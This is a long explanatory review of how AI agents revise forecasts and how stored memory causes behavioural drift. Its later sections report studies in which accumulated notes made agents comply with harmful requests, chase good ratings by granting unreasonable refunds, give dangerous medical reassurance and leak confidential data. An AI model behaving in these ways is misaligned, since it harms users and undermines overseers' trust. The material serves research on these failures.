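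Better evidence seems to help models check facts more than longer reasoning does. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models judging claims from their built-in knowledge scored only about 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Advanced reasoning added about 0.06. The researchers found that access to high-quality, curated evidence was the key to doing better. However, someone has to select that evidence first, and no such collection exists for a rumour that is three hours old.

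That leaves waiting. Suppose a false announcement of the resignation would do ten times as much damage as reporting a true one a day late. If p is the probability that Maas has resigned, announcing it now is better only when

(1 − p) × 10 < p × 1

or when p is above 10/11, about 91 per cent. By this reckoning the agent should hold back even after three independent reports, at 88 per cent. It doesn't have to keep silent, because the morning briefing can mention an unconfirmed report and name its source. Letters already addressed to Maas can wait.

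A fixed delay would not have been enough in this case. After 24 hours, the agent would have found more copies but no correction, because the correction came only on day 19. The agent should wait until it finds confirmation from a separate origin, such as the ministry or a reporter who has spoken to Maas. But its knowledge would become stale if it applied this rule to everything. On day 9, for example, it would have kept writing to Hartog while it looked for a second source. The agent can accept a government's announcement of its own appointment without waiting.

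## Revising beliefs as news arrives: evidence from forecasting

Researchers can judge how well an agent revises its beliefs more easily with forecasting questions than with opinion questions or unresolved rumours, because each belief is a probability, each news article has a date, and an event later settles the answer. They can therefore check what the agent believed on a given day, which articles it could have read by then, and how far that belief was from the truth.

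One check doesn't even need the outcome. A rational forecaster cannot expect in advance to revise in a particular direction, because it would then already have a reason to revise. Suppose the politics agent gives a 10 per cent chance that Piet Maas will resign tomorrow. It expects to see a report of a resignation with probability 0.8 if he resigns and 0.2 if he doesn't. A report would raise its forecast to 31 per cent, as in the rumour calculation, and silence would lower it to 2.7 per cent. The chance of seeing a report is 26 per cent, so the average forecast after tomorrow's news is

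0.26 × 0.31 + 0.74 × 0.027 ≈ 0.10

which equals today's forecast. If an agent's forecasts regularly creep further in the same direction, it reacted too weakly to the early evidence. If they regularly swing back, it reacted too strongly.

### Three months of news, one day at a time

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak et al., 2026) had agents forecast world events while news from early 2026 arrived in its original order. A language model drafted questions from more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles, and filtering left 330 questions, mostly about politics, war and sport. One example is "Who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister?" Agents had to think of the possible answers themselves and could give probabilities to at most five. All the questions opened on 24 December 2025, and their answers became known between 1 January and 28 March 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

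On each simulated day, the agents could search only news articles dated that day or earlier. The full collection held 7.36 million articles from 141 sources, of which about 7.12 million were available at the start and 244,000 arrived over the next 88 days. Each day an agent chose which forecasts to revise. When a question closed, the agent learned the answer and its own score.

Goel and colleagues tested five models at maximum reasoning effort, running each three times. GPT-5.5 ran in the Codex harness, Qwen3.6 Plus in OpenCode, and Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 in Claude Code. They also built a custom version of these harnesses that kept notes on each question and required the agent to update them before the day ended.

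### How the Brier skill score works

The Brier skill score compares the probabilities in a forecast with what happened:

score = 1 − Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the agent gave to answer i, and yᵢ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other. The sum covers all the answers the agent named, plus the right one if it didn't name it. Suppose an agent gives 0.6 to A and 0.3 to B:

| Outcome | Calculation | Score |
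|---|---|---|
| A happens | 1 − (0.6 − 1)² − (0.3 − 0)² | 0.75 |
| B happens | 1 − (0.6 − 0)² − (0.3 − 1)² | 0.15 |
| Neither happens | 1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − (0 − 1)² | −0.45 |
| The agent abstains | 1 − (0 − 1)² | 0 |

An agent can't raise its expected score by exaggerating. If its real beliefs are 0.6 and 0.3, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.15 − 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.45. If it claimed to be certain of A, it would score 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, for an expected score of 0.20.

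A cautious forecast can still score well. In a sample forecast on Goel and colleagues' project website, GPT-5.5 gave a 34 per cent chance to Balendra Shah, who became Nepal's prime minister, and split 43 per cent among four other people. The forecast scored 0.51 because it gave none of those four much probability. Under the agents' instructions, a forecast earned its score for every day it stood, which also rewarded early accuracy.

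### How much the agents revised

GPT-5.5 did best, and its top choice was right on about 25 per cent of questions. The researchers had made the questions hard by removing those that models could answer confidently from old articles. Even in the custom harness, 229 of the 330 questions were not answered correctly by any of the four best models. In the standard harnesses, the three open-weight models (DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen) scored below zero, which is worse than making no forecasts.

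How much a model revises its forecasts depends heavily on the program around it. In early runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus made forecasts on the first day and then skipped ahead, barely revising them, so Goel and colleagues added prompts that encouraged updates. DeepSeek then revised almost every forecast and improved substantially. Qwen forecast only 36.7 per cent of questions, and its score fell as it became more confident in its existing predictions. In the custom harness, both Qwen and GLM improved over time.

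Goel and colleagues also found signs of overconfidence in GPT-5.5. When its final top answer was wrong, it had given that answer a probability of at least 50 per cent in 27.4 per cent of cases and at least 75 per cent in 9.1 per cent. These figures alone don't prove overconfidence, because even a well-calibrated forecaster is wrong on half the answers to which it gives 50 per cent. But GPT-5.5's accuracy was 25 per cent, so it gave a probability of at least 50 per cent to about 68 wrong answers and at most 82 correct ones. At most about 55 per cent of these forecasts were therefore right, and the probabilities it gave them probably averaged more than that.

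### What fresh news adds, and what daily updating loses

Goel and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 under four conditions to separate the effects of news, search and earlier forecasts:

| Condition | Articles available | Earlier forecasts to build on | Right top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily updates, no new articles after the first day | Up to 24 December | Yes | 17.9% |
| Daily updates with daily news | Up to the current day | Yes | 24.8% |
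| Asked afresh one day before the answer | Up to that day | No | 31.2% |
| Asked afresh, with only one search | Results of one query | No | About half of 31.2% |

Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of new articles, which raised the number of right answers from about 59 to about 82 out of 330. A more serious problem with the frozen archive is that GPT-5.5 kept raising its confidence although it had nothing new to read, and its Brier skill score eventually turned negative. This clearly fails the check at the start of this section, since a forecaster has no reason to become steadily more certain without new evidence.

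The second and third rows compare an agent that had followed a question for weeks with one that saw it for the first time. Both could search the same news, but the fresh agent got about 21 more questions right. Goel and colleagues describe this gap as an inefficiency in how the agent adapts. Attachment to old forecasts may explain only part of the gap, because the fresh agent also worked on one question at a time, while the other had to divide its attention among hundreds.

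The fresh agent also had no significant advantage in Brier skill score. In this test, it named the right answer more often but distributed its probabilities poorly, so starting afresh did not clearly improve the agent's beliefs as a whole.

### Why agents did not recover from a poor start

The agents in the main test began with forecasts of different quality, which makes their later improvement hard to compare. Goel and colleagues therefore gave all five models the same weak initial forecasts, taken from Qwen3.6 Plus, and ran them in the custom harness. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, GLM-5.1 improved less, and Qwen hardly improved. None reached zero, the score for making no forecasts, even though the harness showed them their negative scores when questions closed.

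The researchers attribute this to anchoring, or staying too close to an initial estimate. Without reading any news, an agent that had learned only that its forecasts were poor could have brought its score close to zero by lowering all its probabilities. For example, giving 60 per cent to one wrong answer scores −0.36, but cutting that to 10 per cent scores −0.01.

Two features of the test may exaggerate the anchoring. First, the custom harness told agents not to forecast again from scratch unless they found specific new evidence, and to skip questions without any. This advice is sensible when the existing forecast is good, but here it kept agents from replacing bad forecasts. Second, the average included closed questions at their last score, and 122 of the 330 questions closed in January, so agents had little time to improve their forecasts on them. On the 46 questions that every model revised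 at least once, scores rose quickly. The agents could evidently improve a forecast when they returned to it, although these were probably also the questions with the strongest new evidence.

### Too little revision or too much?

Other experiments have found errors in both directions. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) had four agents estimate economic figures shortly before their official release. Rising energy prices, including a 21.2 per cent increase in petrol in one month, pushed US inflation to 3.3 per cent in March, but Qwen3-80B kept its estimate between 2.6 and 2.7 per cent. That was close to core inflation, which excludes food and energy and stood at 2.6 per cent.

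Models in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) made the opposite error, reacting too strongly to new data. They chose batches of candidates to test, received the results and chose again. The researchers measured the models' beliefs from both their written reasoning and the candidates they picked, and checked the revisions against the rule that a rational agent's revisions should be unpredictable. The first results seem to have overwritten most of what the models had believed before.

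The difference may lie in how evidence reaches the model. In the biochemistry tasks, the results appeared in the context. In FutureSim, the agent had to decide whether to search again on a question, and it could miss relevant news entirely. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. Task length may also matter. According to *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' belief revisions in strategic games stayed fairly close to Bayes' rule early on but moved away from it as the interaction continued.

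A newer test suggests that agents do respond to the amount of evidence. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 230 events from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on outcomes. Every model forecast each event on the same fixed dates, using an archive of 18.8 million articles. The paper reports the sum of squared errors itself, so lower is better. The average error fell by 0.071 between dates with the most new evidence, but by only 0.007 between dates with little new evidence.

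Improvement was more closely related to how well a model recorded new evidence than to how often it searched. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation with improvement was 0.74 for recorded evidence, 0.49 for articles opened and 0.31 for searches. The 0.74 figure is based on the models' own notes, so it may partly reflect how thoroughly they write.

### When an agent trusts its own notes too much

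An agent that follows hundreds of questions for three months needs notes, but those notes can preserve its mistakes. In the agents' transcripts, Goel and colleagues observed models treating their own earlier explanations and lessons as established facts, which led to overconfident errors. They call this self-conditioning and don't say how often it happened.

But all three models tested did worse when the researchers stopped them from saving notes. The notes held search findings, results of closed questions and summaries of earlier reasoning. They also helped when a search returned only old or unconvincing articles. Agents with notes often kept a reasonable earlier estimate, while agents without them reasoned from scratch and more easily accepted a plausible but unsupported answer.

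These findings are compatible because a note usually mixes evidence with a conclusion. If the politics agent saves only "Maas's position is secure", it may wrongly discount the news that the coalition has lost its majority. If it also saves the reasons, as a truth maintenance system would, it can identify which reason has changed.

Ye and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled test of notes. The agent either started afresh on each forecast date or received a notebook with its previous assessment, the supporting evidence and open questions. The notebook improved the average score for six models and worsened it for the other six. Claude Opus 4.8's error rose from 0.589 to 0.605 with the notebook. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.554 to 0.546, but mainly because it produced fewer unusable answers. When it gave usable forecasts both with and without the notebook, they were almost equally accurate.

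The notebook cut the cost per forecast for all five proprietary models, by a median of 24 per cent. GPT-5.5's cost fell from $5.85 to $3.90. Notes probably mattered more in FutureSim because its agents had to manage 330 questions at once, whereas a *Forecast-Dojo* agent without notes had only one question and could research it again.

### Writing down the belief and its reasons

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, had the model restate its belief at every step of its research, giving a probability, a confidence level, the evidence for and against, and open questions. Murphy compared this agent with an otherwise similar one without these statements on 400 yes-or-no forecasts. Scores ran from 0 to 100, and a forecaster who always answered 50 per cent would score 50. The written belief raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 3.0 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by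 2.0. GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.4, which may be due to chance.

Murphy also tried applying Bayes' rule explicitly. After each search, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the answer were yes, and then if it were no. A program combined the ratings:

new log-odds = starting log-odds + α · Σ log[(r_yes + 0.5) / (r_no + 0.5)]

Ratings of 8 and 2 give a ratio of 8.5/2.5, or 3.4, so at α = 1 the search would multiply the odds by 3.4. The best version used α = 0.35, which reduces the multiplier to about 1.5. The discount is needed because search results often overlap, and counting each one in full can mean treating copies of a rumour as separate reports.

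On a sample of 80 questions, the best explicit version scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the model's own judgement and 63.1 for keeping the starting probability. The explicit method had an advantage because Murphy had chosen α on the same 80 questions. Bayes' rule remains a good standard for judging revisions, but a calculation is no better than the ratings that go into it, and models seem to estimate those poorly.

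A model's own revisions can be uneven. In one example, an agent made five attempts at forecasting whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one attempt, it started at 50 per cent and fell to 5 per cent after reasoning that efforts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65 per cent after finding President Trump's order and a change on Google Maps, and stayed there through seven more steps. It then submitted 28 per cent after considering that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images that somebody has to redraw. The agent had found the facts behind this last revision earlier but had not yet drawn the conclusion from them. WorldAtlas did not display the name before the deadline.

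Rereading also helped the agents in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026). In one case, an agent revised its forecast after noticing that the question counted only events after the market had opened. In another, an agent replaced a general assumption with information about the specific event. On Polymarket questions, the agents' squared error fell by about 0.03 during their research, while their confidence rose by only 1.6 percentage points. By contrast, GPT-5.5 became more confident but no more accurate when it used the frozen archive.

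### Letting outcomes decide which notes to trust

Forecasting eventually reveals which notes helped. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Live-Evo*, used this to give each saved lesson a weight. Their agent forecasts every event twice, once with advice drawn from its notes and once without. After the outcome, the program adjusts the weights of the notes it used:

new weight = old weight + (error without notes − error with notes)

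If notes reduce the error from 0.30 to 0.20, their weight rises by 0.10. The search ranks notes by similarity multiplied by weight, so a note that matches the question but has led to bad forecasts gradually drops down the list. After the worst forecasts, the agent drafts a new lesson and saves it only if using it improves the forecast on a second attempt at the same question.

Over 10 weeks and 500 forecasting tasks, this approach reduced GPT-4.1-mini's error by 20.8 per cent. Three other models improved much less: GPT-4.1 by 3.0 per cent, GPT-5-mini by 4.5 per cent and Qwen3-8B by 3.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weaker model has more room to improve and makes more errors to learn from. This doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B gained far less than GPT-4.1-mini, since the two started with about the same error.

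The paper's main worked example, an American football game between Cincinnati and Pittsburgh, is also questionable. With notes, the agent raised its forecast for Cincinnati from 35 to 55 per cent, and Cincinnati won. But its reasoning included the final score, a "33-31 victory", and its search record mentions results confirming the outcome. The agent had apparently found a report published after the game. If this happened on other questions too, some of the measured gain comes from leaked answers.

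The method needs frequent, clear outcomes, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit settings where feedback is rare or subjective. The politics agent could use it for votes and appointments but not for judging the quality of a briefing.

### Agents that can see a shared forecast

Goel and colleagues also ran three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 together. Each agent could see only the group's average forecast from the previous day. Over time their forecasts moved towards the average, while the forecasts of agents that ran separately moved apart. This happened even though the agents were told they would gain points only by being more accurate than the others.

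*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) describes such a group with two forces. One pulls each agent towards the others' opinions, and the other pulls it back towards a prior view that comes from its training. For two agents and a single probability, the rule is

new x₁ = x₁ − α(x₁ − x₂) − β(x₁ − b₁)

where b₁ is the first agent's prior view. Suppose the agents start at 80 and 20 per cent, these are also their prior views, and α and β are both 0.25. They settle at 60 and 40 per cent, where the two forces balance. If β is zero, they meet at 50. Three copies of one model probably have similar prior views, so little would keep them apart.

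Moving towards the average can be reasonable, because an average of several forecasts is often better than a single one. Murphy's results improved as he averaged more independent attempts. In FutureSim, the grouped agents were about as accurate as the separate ones. But people could read too much into the agents' agreement, because three agents that agree after seeing the same average provide less evidence than three that reached the same forecast separately.

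### Small steps, and the comparison with people

Goel and colleagues cite a decade of research, including work by Barbara Mellers and Pavel Atanasov, which found that human forecasters who revise continually, in small steps, are more accurate. Bayes' rule also gives small steps when evidence arrives in small pieces. If each of five independent reports multiplies the odds by 1.55, a forecast rises from 50 per cent to 61, 71, 79, 85 and finally 90. Someone who reads the reports only at the end also reaches 90, but their forecast stays at 50 until then. Some news justifies a large step. A minister's confirmed resignation, for example, should move a forecast of their departure almost to certainty at once.

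On the question about Nepal's prime minister, GPT-5.5's revisions followed those of Polymarket's bettors, but less smoothly and with a slight delay. The delay was partly due to the archive's lack of social media posts. GPT-5.5 did better than the market on the Super Bowl and Portugal's presidential run-off, and much worse on the Grammy awards and a British parliamentary by-election.

In the larger comparison in *Forecast-Dojo*, the market was more accurate than the agents from the start and improved more than twice as much. From the first third of an event to the last, the market's error fell from 0.597 to 0.438, while the average error of agents without notebooks fell from 0.670 to 0.606. The market's bettors may have had information that was missing from the archive, so poor revision may not explain the whole gap.

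AI systems have become very strong forecasters overall. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts specialised systems level with or ahead of the best human forecasters on standard questions, and general models about six months behind them. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the specialist companies still finds these agents too confident at times.

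High accuracy doesn't show that a system revises its forecasts well, because it may be redoing its research each time. The same forecaster estimates that a model can do a week of his work in half an hour. People therefore have a practical reason to build on yesterday's forecast, whereas an agent can often start over. In *Forecast-Dojo*, starting over made GPT-5.5's forecasts 50 per cent more expensive and no less accurate. The politics agent could keep its notes for everyday work and occasionally answer an important question without seeing its old forecast. If the two answers differ widely and no news explains the gap, it should recheck the reasons behind both.

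## Behavioural drift and how stored experience causes it

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how an agent acts that neither its instructions nor the evidence it received justify. Later events can show that a forecast was wrong, but not that an agent has become too willing to act or too gloomy in its writing. Suppose the politics agent asks members for approval before it sends letters in their name, and two months later it usually sends them without asking. This counts as drift only if three other explanations are ruled out. Members may have told it to stop asking, in which case it has adapted as they wanted. The developer may have replaced the underlying model in week five, and the new model may behave differently, which a researcher can check by running it without any notes. Or the agent may have skipped the question one time in five all along, so that a few unlucky samples look like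 a trend.

### A hard case: two months of war reporting

Changes in tone are harder to judge. Suppose the agent follows a country at war for two months. Every report it reads is accurate, and most describe deaths and damage. By the end, its briefings on the country are much gloomier than at the start. Some of this change is justified because the country is worse off.

To find out how much, a researcher can save a frozen copy of the agent before the first report arrives and later give it all the reports at once. At 20 reports a day of 1,000 tokens each, two months come to 1.2 million tokens, which fits in the largest contexts. The agent and the copy then write briefings on the same subject, and a judge scores them for gloom from 0 to 10. If A is the agent's average score, F₀ the frozen copy's score without the reports and F₁ its score with them, then

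A − F₀ = (F₁ − F₀) + (A − F₁)

Suppose F₀ is 4.0, F₁ is 6.0 and A is 7.5. The agent has become 3.5 points gloomier. The reports account for 2.0 of those points. The other 1.5 come from the order in which the agent read the reports, from which details it kept in its notes, and possibly from rereading its own gloomy briefings every morning.

The comparison is fair only if the frozen copy receives everything that counts as evidence. If members complained that early briefings were too cheerful, the copy needs those complaints too. Even then, the agent may have learned something useful along the way, such as which ministry's casualty figures turn out to be wrong. A researcher can use the 1.5 points to decide where to look for a fault.

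The 2.0 points are not automatically justified either. Geng and colleagues found that reading a long political text shifted models' answers even on questions the text hardly touched, and a frozen copy that reads two months of war news at once could shift in the same way. A researcher can test for this by varying the subject. Damage to the power grid is a good reason to expect lower exports, but it has no bearing on the quality of a novel published before the war. If both the agent and the copy become more negative about the novel, the reports have influenced answers they shouldn't have.

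### The same experience, at once or in steps

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for skill instead of tone in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The model had already solved all 19 without notes. It still solved them all when it condensed the solutions into lessons in a single pass, but when it revised its lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 10 after ten rounds. The solutions were the same both times, so the repeated rewriting caused the decline. Some rewrites dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, others merged lessons from unrelated puzzles, and later rewrites built on these mistakes.

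The researchers picked the 19 puzzles because the model could solve them, so a second attempt might have gone slightly worse even without notes. They therefore ran a larger check of ten runs on 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5 per cent without notes, 55.1 per cent after one round of updates and 38.5 per cent after ten. Accuracy varied between runs by only about five points, so chance doesn't explain the drop.

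Newer models had the same problem when they managed their own notes over 400 steps. GPT-5.5's score rose from 78 to 80 per cent and then fell to 68. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 40 to 58 per cent and then fell to 48, which was still higher than without notes. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original records and condensing them only when there is a reason to.

### When the stream changes too

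A researcher who compares an agent only with its own past can mistake a change in the stream for a change in the agent. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026), an agent handled 1,867 real emails from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, dating from January 2000 to August 2001. The agent's violations, such as passing on confidential information, accumulated over time. But so did those of an otherwise identical agent without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as Enron approached collapse.

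To separate the two effects, the researchers stopped the stream every 200 messages, copied the agent's memory and put the same 40 requests to each copy. They counted a violation only if the agent with memory committed it, its twin without memory did not, and the unsafe content could have come from a stored note. On two simulated streams, from a medical practice and a university office, the violation rate rose to 30–50 per cent for memory designs that searched widely through old notes. It mostly stayed at 10–20 per cent for a design that kept only recent messages. The researchers had picked requests that caused violations in a trial run, so these rates don't predict how often such errors would happen in an office.

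Al-Tawaha and colleagues also shuffled the messages before the agent received them. The rate still rose with the amount stored, so what had accumulated mattered more than its order. For the war example, this suggests examining the agent's notes before examining which report came first.

A change in behaviour is easier to call unjustified by the evidence when the stored information plainly has nothing to do with the task. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), agents did professional work for a user while holding notes about that user's private habits. For example, an agent merging a large product catalogue had a note that the user skims novels. The right setting for the data check was "comprehensive", but the note could tip the agent towards "quick". Across eight models, such notes pushed between 38 and 83 per cent of the critical settings towards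 a worse value, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for equally long notes about neutral habits.

These are worst cases, because the researchers rewrote each scenario several times to make the effect as large as possible. Some of the effect also came from wording that the notes and scenarios shared. When the researchers moved the notes to other scenarios so that the wording no longer matched, 85 per cent of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 per cent in GPT-5.4.

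### Harmless tasks, then harmful requests

Experience from entirely harmless work can also weaken an agent's caution, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026). They tested seven models with fixed weights. For the web tests, each agent first collected experience from 812 ordinary tasks on simulated shops, forums and similar sites. A program called Agent Workflow Memory condensed the records into reusable procedures. The researchers then gave the agent harmful requests, and the harness added the three most relevant procedures to the context at each step. In a simulated household, the agents saved experience from 269 harmless tasks and then faced 269 hazardous ones.

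The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the agents carried out, without and with the saved experience. BrowserART has 100 requests involving a web browser, and the researchers used 657 web cases from Agent-SafetyBench.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
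| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

With saved experience, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with six more requests out of 100 on BrowserART, which could be chance. But all 21 comparisons went in the same direction, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. On the web tests, the choice of model still mattered more than saved experience. Claude with saved experience complied less often than any other model without it.

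The researchers also used ReasoningBank, which adds notes while the agent works. Compliance with harmful requests rose early, then levelled off, and did not return to its starting level for any model. In the longest run, Qwen3-32B worked through more than 800 harmless tasks, and its rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52 to just over 55 per cent, a small change for so much experience.

### Notes on how to act, but not on when to refuse

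Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to what the notes contain. A record of a finished task describes how to get things done but seldom when to stop, because a harmless task gives the agent no reason to stop. In one household case, the request was to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. The agent retrieved notes about activating important objects, moving things and breaking a task into steps, none of which mentioned candles or fire. It cited all three and planned to put the burning candle in the cabinet.

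Three annotators examined cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. On BrowserART, they attributed 95 per cent of GPT-4o's cases and 91 per cent of Claude's to notes that encouraged action. Some of these notes described steps that are risky in the wrong setting, and others gave only general procedures. In the household tasks, however, they attributed 26 per cent of GPT-4o's cases and 39 per cent of Claude's to notes that had mainly helped the agent write its plan in the required format. The agent had previously been safe in these cases only because its plan didn't work, so part of the increase in unsafe household responses reflects greater competence rather than less caution.

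The annotators' percentages for BrowserART are consistent with 20 requests changing from safe to unsafe for GPT-4o and 11 for Claude. The net increases in unsafe responses with ReasoningBank were 14 and 5, so about six requests per model probably changed from unsafe to safe. Some answers evidently change from run to run regardless of what the notes contain.

Longer prompts can also make models less reliable, so the researchers ran a control. They removed the notes and padded the instructions with extra description until the prompt was as long as before. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests carried out:

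| Model and test | Without notes | With notes | Equally long prompt, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, BrowserART | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, BrowserART | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o, household | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, household | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |

Length therefore explains very little of the increase. In the household test, the padding repeated the instruction to plan step by step, and this did not make the agents more compliant. But the control doesn't show which feature of the notes caused the increase. In the household examples, a sentence above the notes described them as possibly helpful for solving the task, which already implies that the agent should do the task. A further control could keep that sentence and fill the notes with facts unrelated to acting.

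The number of notes retrieved also mattered. GPT-4o complied with more harmful web requests when the harness retrieved more notes at a time. In the household, Qwen3-14B did consistently worse with seven or nine notes than with one or three. One would expect this if each note made the agent slightly more likely to act. The results also mean that a developer can reduce the effect by retrieving fewer notes.

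### One refund and a sudden change

The change can be much larger than in these tests. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B repair software for three rounds and save the strategies that worked. With those strategies in its context, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In the remaining quarter of cases it neither refused nor succeeded, so harm increased less than the fall in refusals suggests.

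The same researchers found a second kind of drift, in which an agent repeats actions that earned good ratings in the past. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. Models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often chose the action with the best record over the one the situation called for, at an average rate of 71.8 per cent across the models. In one medical case, where reassurance had earned good ratings, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the histories, no model made this kind of mistake.

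By the definition used here, such an agent has drifted because it treats customers' ratings as evidence of something they don't measure. The ratings are evidence of what customers like, but they don't establish what the shop allows or what a patient needs. Calling this drift is debatable, since one could say instead that the agent has learned what it was rewarded for. A new employee who saw that every refund earned top marks might also conclude that the shop wanted refunds.

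The histories in these 40 cases were invented, so Shao and colleagues also let a customer service agent build its own. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-72B, dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and every ten rounds the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs show that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, and that it then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

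Safety declined gradually, rather than suddenly, when the researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models for 200 steps on coding problems the models had written themselves. A likely reason is that each training step changes the weights only slightly, whereas a new note can affect the next request in full. However, the evidence for this contrast is thin. The sudden change comes from a single simulated history tested every ten rounds, and the published curves for weight training are smoothed, which would make any abrupt drop look more gradual.

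Stored experience can also change behaviour gradually. *MemEvoBench* (2026) attributes unsafe habits to many similar memories that build up under biased feedback, rather than to isolated errors. If one refund caused the trouble, deleting the note about it may be enough. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a program that looks for such a note by neutralising one memory, letting the agent act again, and comparing its next action and the outcome with the original. If an unsafe action disappears, the memory probably caused it. But if a hundred notes each make the agent slightly more willing to act, neutralising any one of them may have no visible effect.

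### The same 40 cases with newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) repeated the test with 11 newer models, again using 40 cases in the same four fields. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses without and with the rewarded histories for four of the models. Each field seems to have had ten cases, so a difference of ten percentage points would be a single case.

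| Model | Sales | Customer service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In customer service, ten of the 11 models gave unsafe responses in at least 90 per cent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave none in any field, so the weakness is avoidable, although the report doesn't explain what made the difference. But the same model became more compliant in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Resisting a misleading reward apparently doesn't protect a model from notes that merely describe how to finish tasks.

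The replication is not fully independent, because several researchers worked on both studies. It also relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro alone to judge the responses, while the original study also used human judgement. In sales, ten of the models gave unsafe responses in at least 40 per cent of cases even without a history, so the sales cases are weaker evidence about memory than the customer service cases.

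Both studies tested prompt instructions meant to reduce the problem. Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, which lowered the average rate of unsafe responses from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. The instruction raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. In the replication, the instruction cut GPT-5.2's rate in sales from 100 per cent to zero but left it at 100 per cent in customer service. Kimi K2's rate in sales rose from 80 to 100 per cent.

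### Staying in character over 40 encounters

An agent can also change by losing track of its identity and goals. *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) tested pairs of characters in 40 consecutive social scenes. In each scene, each character had a private goal, such as persuading a friend to watch a certain film. Language models played the characters, and people took part for comparison. GPT-4 scored each performance from 0 to 10 for believability and for how far the character achieved its goal.

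When the models had the full text of all earlier scenes in their context, both scores fell as the scenes went on. GPT-4o's scores fell more than those of Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1. The models repeated themselves, took on the other character's personality and pursued goals from earlier scenes. People's scores stayed high throughout.

Short summaries largely solved this. After each scene, a model wrote 200 to 300 words on what had happened, which negotiating tactics had worked and what the character had learned about the other person. With these summaries instead of the full text, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 kept nearly perfect scores, and Llama 3.1's scores fell much less. Condensing experience damaged it in the puzzle solver, which kept rewriting its lessons, but here the model summarised each scene once and did not revise the summary.

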